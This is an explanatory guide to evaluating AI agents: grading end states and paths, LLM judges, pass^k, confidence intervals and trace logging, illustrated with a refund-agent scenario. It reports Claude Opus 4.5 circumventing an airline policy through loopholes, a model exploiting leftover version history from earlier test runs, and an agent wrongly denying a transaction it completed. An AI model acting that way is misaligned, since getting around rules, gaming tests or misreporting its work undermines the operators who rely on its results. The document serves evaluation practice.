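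Measuring side effects separately also changes how a tester judges a fix. When the researchers instructed three models to ask before any external write or any write to something the user hadn't named, unauthorized writes fell by 52% to 71%, but success rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A grader that checked only the goal would have recorded the drop in success but not the drop in unauthorized writes.

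### Milestones and forbidden events

An end state shows what changed but not in what order, and some tasks should change nothing. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, grades events during the run instead. One expert wrote its 1,032 scenarios, and another played the agent to check that the grading worked.

In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn on the service, find the contact, call the messaging tool and leave the right message in the database. Lu and colleagues call these events milestones. The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the third, so the milestones form a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of which events must come before others.

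A program compares each milestone with each turn of the run and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1, so a text message can count even if its wording differs slightly from the milestone's. It then matches milestones to turns in the required order so that the average similarity is as high as possible. This average is the run's score, M.

Events that must not happen are called minefields. One scenario needs the current time, but none of the agent's tools provides it. If the agent calls the tool that calculates time differences anyway, it must have made up a time. Any match with a minefield reduces the score to zero:

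score = M × 1[F = 0]

F is the similarity to the minefields, and the bracketed term is 1 if F is zero and 0 otherwise.

Ruth's scenario could have three milestones, in this order: the agent finds her record by email, it looks up order 1041, and a $64 refund for that order appears in the database. A call to refund order 1018 would be a minefield. Runs A and B score 1, run C scores 2/3, and run D scores 1 × 0 = 0. But an agent that refunded the lamp twice would also score 1, because each milestone only has to occur once, so milestones work best together with a check of the end state.

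### Whether to grade the path

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't anticipate. It recommends usually grading what the agent produced instead. Run B is an example of a run that a fixed-sequence test would misjudge.

But some rules govern how the agent reaches the end state. Sierra acknowledges that an agent can pass a τ-bench task after returning an item without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the policy but produces the same final database. Checking the end state can also miss a breach of the shop's rule about identifying customers. An agent can hardly break that rule in Ruth's scenario, because Ruth doesn't know her order numbers and the agent needs `find_customer` to get them. If she instead opened with the order number from a receipt, an agent could refund the lamp without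 identifying her, and the end state would be the same as in run A. In the real shop, that agent would discuss Ruth's order with anyone who had found her receipt.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's own example of a grader for a refund task requires certain tool calls. The agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, in any order. A check on the agent's path is justified if it enforces a written rule, so the shop's grader should check that the agent identified the customer first, but not when it read the policy.

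CRM-Agent-Bench combines both kinds of check. Each task's author chooses from six:

- which actions the agent must complete, and how many times
- which arguments those calls must contain
- which calls must come before others
- what the agent must tell the customer
- what the database must contain at the end
- which actions, arguments or changes are forbidden

A run passes only if it passes every check the author chose. The order check ignores unrelated calls between the expected ones, so an agent can look something up again without failing it.

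In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 payment, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. When the simulated customer pressed it for details that the tools hadn't returned, it claimed it had made up the earlier result, and later repeated the whole checkout. The checks on actions, arguments, order and replies all passed. The mistake showed only in the end state, where the customer had 310 points instead of 155.

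In another run, a customer asked GPT-5.5 to cancel someone else's appointment. The agent called the cancellation tool twice, the tool rejected both calls, and the agent told the customer that it couldn't help. The database was unchanged and the reply was fine, but the run failed because CRM-Agent-Bench counts forbidden attempts even when a tool blocks them. The rule makes sense for the shop too, because its real refund tool wouldn't block a late refund.

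Checks on call order seldom decide a result by themselves. In a separate set of 3,330 runs with six models, 592 failed, only 16 of them solely because of call order. Even if all 16 verdicts were unfair, correcting them would raise the success rate by only about half a percentage point. Another 86 runs failed solely because calls were missing or not repeated enough, so it matters more to require only necessary calls. Banerjee and colleagues don't report in how many of those 86 runs the agent had found a legitimate alternative.

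Combining the methods gives a grader for Ruth's scenario:

```
passed =
    refunds == [(order 1041, $64)]
    and nothing else changed, except an escalation of order 1018
    and find_customer succeeded before the first get_order
    and no issue_refund call named order 1018, even a failed one
    and no message to Ruth claims a refund that doesn't exist
```

A program can check the first four lines. The last usually needs a model, because the agent could word the claim in many ways.

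### A solution the policy didn't foresee

Sometimes an agent follows every written rule and still does something the rules were meant to prevent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) gives an example from τ²-bench's airline tasks. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader counted refusal as the correct outcome. Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification. It also upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flight, which is permitted in that cabin.

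In both cases the run failed because the final database differed from the expected one, but it isn't obvious that this should count as a failure. Anthropic's testing guide says the model found a better solution for the user, while the system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Cancelling and rebooking was even the correct solution in the airline task described in the first section, where the customer had booked less than 24 hours earlier.

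Two experts could easily disagree about whether these runs succeeded, so the scenario needs fixing before any grader can judge them fairly. The airline has to decide whether to forbid one method of changing a flight or prevent the change altogether. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of changing a flight, the model stopped using the loopholes.

The verdicts affected the comparison between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0%. With corrected tasks and grading, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other faults, so it isn't clear how much of the new 10-point difference comes from the loopholes.

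### Grading without a database

Comparing end states requires a simulated system backed by real data, which can take a lot of work to build. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, note that AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, along with some 1,800 test programs. Their team at PayPal tried to keep the end-state comparison while using a language model to work out the state.

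Each of the 208 scenarios contains the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the starting data, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. Language models play the user and the tools. After every tool call, another model, the state tracker, infers what the database would now contain, recording a change only if the tool reported success. It rereads the whole trace each time instead of updating its previous answer, so that a mistake at one step doesn't carry over to the next. When the conversation ends, a judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario, and decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the user or the agent was at fault.

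In run C, the tracker would find no successful `issue_refund` call and leave the list of refunds empty, so the judge should fail the run despite the agent's message. In run D, the tracker should list two refunds.

A separate judge found invented information in the simulated tools' responses in 1.33% of runs and in the simulated users' messages in 0.67%. These rates rose when Chuang and colleagues removed facts from the scenarios, because the models invented the missing facts. The judges agreed with two human experts more than 90% of the time.

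That leaves room for errors as large as the differences between agents. GPT-5 completed 85.76% of the test scenarios at high reasoning effort and 80.53% at a lower setting. The ranking may still be right if the judge makes similar mistakes at both settings. Agreement with people doesn't show that PayPal's real systems would have responded as the simulated tools did. Language models also did poorly at predicting how a call changes a database in EnvSimBench's exact-match tests. For the shop, which has five simple tools, a small coded database is cheaper and more reliable. An inferred state is more useful for tools that don't exist yet.

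### Using a model as a grader

No database records whether the agent explained its refusal clearly. For questions like this, testers give a model a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have it judge the trace. If the rubric asks whether the agent "handled the refunds well", two models, or the same model on two days, may judge by different standards. These criteria are easier to apply consistently:

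1. The agent told Ruth that it had refunded $64 for the lamp.
2. The agent told Ruth that the kettle was past the 30-day limit.
3. The agent did not promise an exception.

Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension. It also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, because otherwise it may invent a reason for a verdict. If a trace breaks off before Ruth asks about the kettle, "Unknown" is the right answer to the second question. The shop shouldn't count that answer as a pass, and a person should look at the run. If the same criterion often produces "Unknown", the judge probably isn't receiving the right part of the trace.

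Chong and colleagues ask the judge about one criterion at a time, repeat each question and take the majority vote. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). In practice the gain is smaller, because a judge that misinterprets a criterion tends to misinterpret it every time.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, the judge sees only the user's instructions, the criteria and the agent's messages. Programs check everything else, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing payment. The judge must quote the passage that supports each verdict, and a program confirms that the quotation appears in the conversation. This prevents invented evidence, but the judge can still miss things. In the run with the duplicate checkout, the judge reported no contradiction, even though the agent had denied carrying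 out a transaction it had completed.

### Checking the judge against people

Banerjee and colleagues had people rate 108 of the judge's decisions, with two raters for each. The raters agreed on 96, and the judge gave the same verdict on 92 of those. In all four of the others, the judge failed a reply that both raters accepted. The sample deliberately included many failures, so 92 out of 96 isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy on ordinary runs.

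A judge can have a high overall rate of agreement with human labels and still pass many bad runs. Suppose two of the shop's support staff label 100 runs, passing 80 and failing 20. A judge passes 78 of the good runs and 8 of the bad ones. It agrees with the staff on 90 runs, compared with 80 for a judge that passed everything, but it has passed 40% of the bad runs.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The staff pass 80% of runs and the judge passes 86%, so pₑ = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716, and κ is about 0.65. A judge that passed everything would score 0. For comparison, kappa between the human raters in CRM-Agent-Bench was 0.78.

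The shop can also use the labelled runs to correct the judge's pass rate. If the judge passes a share s of good runs and a share f of bad ones, and its overall pass rate is q, the true success rate is (q − f) / (s − f). Here s is 0.975 and f is 0.40. If the judge later passes 90% of a new agent's runs, the corrected figure is about 87%. This assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with the new agent. Also, 20 bad runs give only a rough value for f. The shop should therefore label some runs again whenever it changes the agent, the rubric or the judging model.

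When the staff disagree with each other, the cause is often an unclear criterion. If one thinks "I'll see what I can do" promises an exception and the other doesn't, the shop should settle the question in the rubric before it tries to improve the judge.

### Partial credit

A single pass or fail result doesn't distinguish an agent that stops one step short from one that crashes immediately. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails at the start. Chong and colleagues measure the share of subgoals the agent achieved. They also measure how quickly it achieved them, either by rewarding early progress or by dividing the final share by the number of turns. Dividing by turns suits Ruth's scenario better, because she decides when to mention the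 kettle.

Simple averages can mislead when some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose Ruth's scenario has five subgoals: identify her, look up the lamp, refund it, confirm the refund to her and decline the kettle. Run C achieves four if the judge accepts the false confirmation, and run D also achieves four. Both score 80%, although run C misinformed Ruth and run D gave away $28.

ToolSandbox prevents this by reducing the score to zero if a forbidden event occurs. The shop could give partial credit for the five subgoals but none to a run with a forbidden refund or a false claim. Runs C and D would then score 0, while an agent that identified Ruth, looked up the lamp and then stopped would score 40%.

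Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether to release an agent, because a customer who is still waiting for her $64 gains little from the steps the agent got right. It can also raise scores substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 27 points higher on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit than without it.

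## How many runs are needed and which score to report

Suppose the shop runs Ruth's scenario eight times without changing the agent, the tools or Ruth's instructions. The agent passes six runs and fails the other two by refunding the kettle. After a single run, the agent would have seemed either to always pass or to always fail.

### Why the same agent passes and fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. A different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call, whose result affects everything after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give an example from a coding task. Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched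 a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Both runs used a temperature of 0, which should make the model always choose the most likely token. Runs still differ at this setting because rounding in the model's calculations varies with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. An agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. A temperature of 0 did not reduce this spread, but it lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Testers should therefore test at the temperature customers will get, as Miller (2024) also advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

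Scores can vary much more between runs on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

More capable models are not necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails the task, and 0 if it passes half the time. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The agents tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

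### Variation within and between scenarios

An agent's score also depends on which scenarios the tester happened to write. If scenario i has a true success rate of pᵢ, and the average over all scenarios is p̄, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the variance between scenarios, and the second is the variance within them. Suppose one agent always passes one scenario and passes another half the time, while a second agent passes each scenario 75% of the time. Both agents average 75%, with a total variance of 0.1875. For the first agent, a third of that variance is between scenarios (0.0625) and the rest is within them (0.125). For the second agent, all of it is within scenarios.

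If the shop runs n scenarios K times each, the variance of its average score is:

Var(pᵢ)/n + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nK)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each scenario twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds in this example.

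With a fixed budget of runs, it is therefore best to use as many scenarios as possible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculate that 100 scenarios with 4 runs each can give a standard error 68% lower than 10 scenarios with 40 runs each. They assume that the variance between scenarios is five times the variance within them. Their calculation leaves out the work of writing scenarios, which may cost the shop far more than the runs.

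The balance between run-to-run and scenario-to-scenario variation differs widely from test to test. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scores on all nine metrics varied more between repeated runs of the same scenario than between scenarios. The shop needs a first batch of repeated runs to measure both kinds of variation in its own tests.

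A team can concentrate its repeat runs on the scenarios with mixed results. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-controlling agents, ran its 23 most variable tasks four times each and the other 19 once. These 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which would have taken 126 runs.

### pass@k and pass^k

A tester who has repeated runs can ask how often at least one of k runs succeeds, or how often all k do. The first probability is pass@k and the second is pass^k. For one scenario with c successes in n runs, the estimates are:

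pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Eight runs contain C(8, 3) = 56 sets of three. The refund agent passed six runs, so C(6, 3) = 20 of these sets contain only passes, and pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. Only two runs failed, so every set of three contains at least one pass, and pass@3 is 1.

Cubing the observed success rate gives a different answer, 0.75³ = 42%. This is the chance of drawing three passes if each run goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so the same pass can count two or three times. Real repeats are separate runs, so the estimate from sets of three uses three different runs in each set. If the agent's true success rate is 75%, its true pass^3 is 42%. Over many batches of eight runs, the estimate from sets averages 42%, while cubing the observed rate averages 47%. The estimate from a single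 batch can be too high or too low, and the 36% here may well be off.

The same shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed when it introduced the estimator above. The error can be noticeable even with many runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and used the shortcut for pass^20. It reports 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

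### Why the average success rate is not enough

The earlier agent, with true success rates of 100% and 50% on two scenarios, has a pass^3 of 100% on the first and 12.5% on the second, so the mean is 56%. Cubing its 75% average would give 42%, which is correct only for an agent that passes each scenario 75% of the time. The tester has to calculate pass^k for each scenario first and then average the results.

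The gap can be much larger in practice. When Sierra introduced pass^k in 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks. If every task had that success rate, pass^8 would be 2%. The actual figure was about 25%, because the agent passed some tasks nearly every time.

The 42% (0.75³) is the chance that the agent serves three customers correctly when each customer's problem is drawn separately at random from the two scenarios. The 56% is the chance when all three have the same randomly drawn problem.

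The choice of score can change which agent looks best. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 runs, the highest figure, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. (These pass^20 figures use the shortcut, so they are probably a little high.)

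*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows how pass@k can miss a problem. It gave each simulated tool call up to a 60% chance of a random error or delay. Pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell sharply. The agents could usually still succeed at least once in three attempts, but they succeeded all three times much less often.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on. Pass@k suits a coding agent if a program can run several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. The refund agent's mistakes cost money, and a second attempt doesn't recover the $28 for the kettle, so the shop should report the ordinary success rate and pass^3. It should also read some failures before it trusts a low pass^3. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that faulty tasks substantially lowered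 pass^5 on τ-bench.

### Calculating the uncertainty

Eight runs are too few to estimate a single scenario's success rate precisely. With six passes out of eight, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 41% to 93%. After eight passes out of eight, the true rate could still be as low as 69% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% would take about 300 passes in a row, as with the matching tool calls.

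Suppose the shop runs 50 scenarios eight times each, and the agent passes 320 of the 400 runs. If the 400 results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 2 percentage points. But the eight runs of Ruth's scenario are not independent evidence about how the agent handles other customers, because all eight results might have changed together if the shop had written a different scenario.

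The remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by scenario:

1. Work out the success rate for each of the 50 scenarios.
2. Take the standard deviation of these 50 rates, say 27 points.
3. Divide it by √50, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval is then about 72% to 88%, instead of 76% to 84%. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their standard-error formula, which divides by the total number of runs, although their later analysis separates the two sources of variance correctly.

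Another method, the bootstrap, draws 50 scenarios at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and averages the results of all eight runs of each one drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a set of averages, and the middle 95% of them forms the interval. The bootstrap also works for pass^3. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used the bootstrap for GPT-5.2's single-run success rate of 46.3% and got an interval of 43.1% to 49.4%. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have given an interval less than a third as wide.

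Results from different scenarios can also be related. The five versions of Ruth's scenario differ in one fact each, and an agent that ignores delivery dates will fail several of them, so the shop should treat the five as one group, or cluster, and resample whole groups in the bootstrap. On one reading test where many questions referred to the same passage, Miller found that accounting for groups made the standard error three times as large.

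### Comparing two versions

The shop rewrites the agent's instructions, and the success rate rises from 80% to 85%. To tell whether a change of this size is real, it first has to decide how often it will accept a wrong answer. By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of independent runs per version is then:

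(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. "Independent" here means 900 different scenarios for each version. Running Ruth's scenario 900 times would show only whether the new version handles that scenario better.

A paired comparison needs fewer scenarios. Both versions attempt the same ones, and the shop analyses the difference in success rate on each. Because a hard scenario tends to be hard for both versions, much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. Miller's formula for the number of scenarios is:

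n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, K is the number of runs per scenario, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two versions' average variances within scenarios, and ω² is the variance of the true difference across scenarios. Suppose we estimate from earlier runs that σ²_A and σ²_B are both 0.10 and ω² is 0.01.

| Design | Scenarios per version | Runs per version |
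|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios for each version, one run each | 903 | 903 |
| Same scenarios, one run each | 660 | 660 |
| Same scenarios, four runs each | 189 | 756 |
| Same scenarios, eight runs each | 110 | 880 |

With its 50 scenarios and eight runs of each, the shop can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. It would need 34 runs per scenario to detect 5 points, and no number of runs would let it detect 3. The paired difference in its current results is 5 points, with a standard error of 2.6 and an interval of about 0 to 10 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 4.7.

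In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that two typical models have to differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, an older set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the comparison or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Doing both works well because most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from variation between runs, which averaging reduces.

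If the shop has only one run of each scenario, it can compare the scenarios where the two versions' results differ. Suppose that, out of 50 scenarios, the new version passes six that the old one fails and fails two that the old one passes. This is an 8-point improvement, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Differences by scenario also show whether one case accounts for most of the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a lead of 0.054 in which a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

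If the shop only wants to know which version does better on these 50 scenarios, for example because they cover every request it allows the agent to handle, it can leave out ω² and count only the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate sample sizes this way. For a typical agent in their study, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole 500-task benchmark per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures don't cover the uncertainty about performance on other tasks.

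More scenarios also do little when the uncertainty comes from another source, such as the choice of scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and found that if a benchmark has tested models in only a few scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would barely make its ranking of the models more reliable. This matters to a shop that picks a model from a public leaderboard, but not to one that compares two versions in the scaffold it will deploy.

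Trying many changes also raises the risk of a false positive. If the shop tests 20 useless changes and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). Software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for the number of comparisons. The shop can also retest the winning change on new scenarios.

### Runs that fail together

All these calculations assume that one run doesn't affect another. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory can make several runs fail for the same reason. If a leftover lamp refund spoils every run after the first, the eight runs provide only one independent result. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs.

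If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, n runs are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. Eight runs with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent runs.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much the machines alone can change an agent's score. The team ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model under six limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail under strict limits and 0.5% with no limits, and the score was 6 percentage points higher without limits. Relaxing the limits to three times the recommended amount cut the errors to 2.1% but did not measurably change the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The test had become easier because the agent could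 now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test conditions match. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. The shop can alternate runs of the two versions so that a slow hour affects both. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* ran its baseline agent in the same queue as the candidates, and the baseline's totals in two sessions of 512 runs differed by only 1.2 points.

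*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) removes runs that ended because of infrastructure problems, such as those with a dead test environment or no tool calls, before calculating reliability. Repeating these runs is safer than discarding them, as it is for runs spoiled by a faulty simulated user, and the same rule should apply to both versions. If the agent itself used up the memory, the run should count as a failure if the deployed agent would have the same limit.

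### Reporting cost, time and limits

A higher success rate can come from spending more. The shop's results for its two versions might look like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 320 of 400 (80%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| 95% interval, by scenario | 72–88% | 79–91% |
| Mean pass^3 | 64% | 68% |
| Mean cost per run | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| Cost per passed run | $0.13 | $0.29 |
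| Time within which 95% of runs finished | 70 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Runs stopped by the step limit | 2 | 14 |

The cost per passed run includes the money spent on failures. The new version costs $60 more over 400 runs. If the 5-point gain is real, it handles 20 more of those runs correctly, at $3 for each additional success. The shop can compare that with the cost of staff correcting a wrong refund.

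The mean alone can hide large differences between runs. If seven runs cost $0.08 each and the eighth costs $1.20, the mean is $0.22, which is not close to the cost of any run. Rabanser and colleagues found that token and compute use varied a lot between identical runs, especially on the open-ended assistant tasks of the GAIA benchmark. The shop should report the median and a high percentile as well as the mean, which it needs for its budget.

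Limits on steps, time and spending belong in the report because they can change the result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when a time limit cuts runs short, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in score. They also cite cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude. If the new version's 14 runs that reached the shop's step limit had all passed, its success rate would have been 88.5%. The shop can repeat those runs with a higher limit to see how many pass, but it should then also repeat the old version's two runs that reached the limit.

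## What to record during a run

When Ruth's scenario fails because the agent refunded the kettle, the database shows an extra $28 refund but not its cause. The agent may have misread the delivery date, or the scaffold may never have sent it the 30-day rule. Repeating the run may not show which happened, because the agent can act differently the next time, so the harness has to record the evidence during the run.

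### What a diagnosis needs

| Record | Without it, nobody can tell |
|---|---|
| Exact input to each model call | whether the agent had the 30-day rule and the date when it decided |
| Tools on offer, with their descriptions | whether the agent could have escalated the request |
| Each call and its arguments | which order the agent refunded, and how much it paid |
| Complete result of each call | whether `get_order` returned the delivery date |
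| State before and after each call | whether a refund came from this call or an earlier run |
| Errors, word for word | whether a misleading message prompted a second payment |
| Start and end times | whether the model or a slow tool used up the time limit |
| Tokens used in each model call | which step made one run cost $1.20 when the others cost $0.08 |
| Stop reasons | whether the agent finished or reached a limit |
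| Versions of the model, instructions, scaffold, tools and scenario | whether two runs differ by chance or because someone changed something |
| Grader's input, rubric and decision | whether the agent failed or the grader misjudged it |

The model's exact input is hard to reconstruct after a run because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each contribute part of it. The harness should therefore save the final request the scaffold sends, not just the template used to build it. For example, a scaffold might drop the oldest messages from a long conversation, including the one that contains the refund policy. If the trace contains only the template, the agent will seem to have ignored the policy, even though the policy was no longer in its input.

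Intermediate results are worth recording because an error can surface far from its source. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a refund system with several agents. One agent approves a refund and gives the justification in a field called `reason`, but the refund tool expects `refund_reason_code`, so the next agent's call fails. A log of errors alone would point to the agent that made the call, while the first agent's output shows where the wrong field name came from.

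### Traces as trees

Tracing software usually stores a run as a tree of timed operations, called spans. Each span has an ID, a start time, a duration and the ID of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Here is part of a run in which the agent refunded the kettle, just after it had asked Ruth for the price:

```
ID  Parent  Operation                        Start    Duration
1   none    run of Ruth's scenario            0.0 s    44.0 s
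11  1         invoke_agent refund-agent      31.1 s     6.0 s
12  11          chat (model call)            31.2 s     2.9 s
                  last message received: "The kettle was $28."
                  output: get_order("1018"), issue_refund("1018", 28)
13  11          execute_tool get_order       34.1 s     0.1 s
                  result: kettle, $28, delivered 1 May 2026
14  11          execute_tool issue_refund    34.2 s     0.3 s
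                  result: success
15  14            database write             34.3 s     0.1 s
                  refunds before: order 1041, $64
                  refunds after:  order 1041, $64; order 1018, $28
```

In span 12, the model requested the order lookup and the kettle refund at the same time, so it had not seen the delivery date when it asked for the refund. The sequence of tool calls alone suggests that the agent saw the date and refunded the kettle anyway. Reminding the agent of the 30-day rule may not help if it issues the refund before reading the order.

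The parent of span 15 identifies the call that changed the database, which helps when several calls run at the same time. The start times have to come from the harness's clock, because the simulated shop's clock stays at 10:00 throughout the run.

Every operation in this trace succeeded. Wang, Pei and colleagues give a similar example, in which an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it without raising an error. A trace with only the operations and their status would not reveal either mistake, so the harness also has to save each operation's contents.

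### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard names for recording what generative AI systems do. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its activity, so different monitoring tools can read the same data.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. The project now maintains them in a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they moved in June 2026 and, on 21 August, still had the status "Development" and no official release. Attribute names can change, as when `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`, so each trace should include the version of the conventions it follows.

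OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, both from before the move, specify which fields a program should normally record and which it should record only if the developer opts in.

| Information | Main fields | Opt-in only? |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | No |
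| Agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | No |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | No |
| Why the model stopped | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | No |
| Type of error | `error.type` | No |
| Tool's name and the call's ID | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | No |
| Instructions and messages | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Yes |
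| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Yes |

With only the normal fields, the trace above would show that `issue_refund` succeeded, but not which order the agent refunded or for how much, so a correct refund for the lamp would look the same as a forbidden one for the kettle. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is often large and sensitive, but suggests recording it where the volume is manageable and privacy rules permit, such as before a product's release. Tests with an invented customer usually meet both conditions, so the shop should turn these fields on.

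The shop also needs to add its own fields, because the list has none for the state of a database before and after a call. The list includes a grader's score and explanation, but not the rubric or the material the grader saw. `error.type` gives a category such as "timeout", but the wording the agent read appears only in the messages sent to the model afterwards.

### Inside the agent or at its boundaries

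In November 2026, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues) surveyed 90 studies and distinguished three things to record: the run as a whole, individual calls to models and tools, and communication between agents or systems. Existing methods cover communication less consistently, because a useful record must show who sent each message and which task it belonged to. Most methods save inputs, results and timing, but fewer save reasoning or permissions. A record of permissions would show, for instance, that the refund agent's account can pay late refunds.

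Most of the methods add recording code to the scaffold. AgentTrace, one of the systems in the survey, wraps the agent's functions so that each call saves its arguments and return value. This code has access to the step and the messages that led to a call, but it can miss what happens outside the scaffold.

The alternative is to intercept traffic at the boundary between the agent and its tools or the operating system. AgentSight does this with small monitoring programs in the operating system, so nobody has to change the agent. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of a tool based on the same technique in October 2026. Interception captures what the agent sent and received, but someone still has to work out which step caused each exchange. Wang, Sun and colleagues found only a few methods that combine both approaches.

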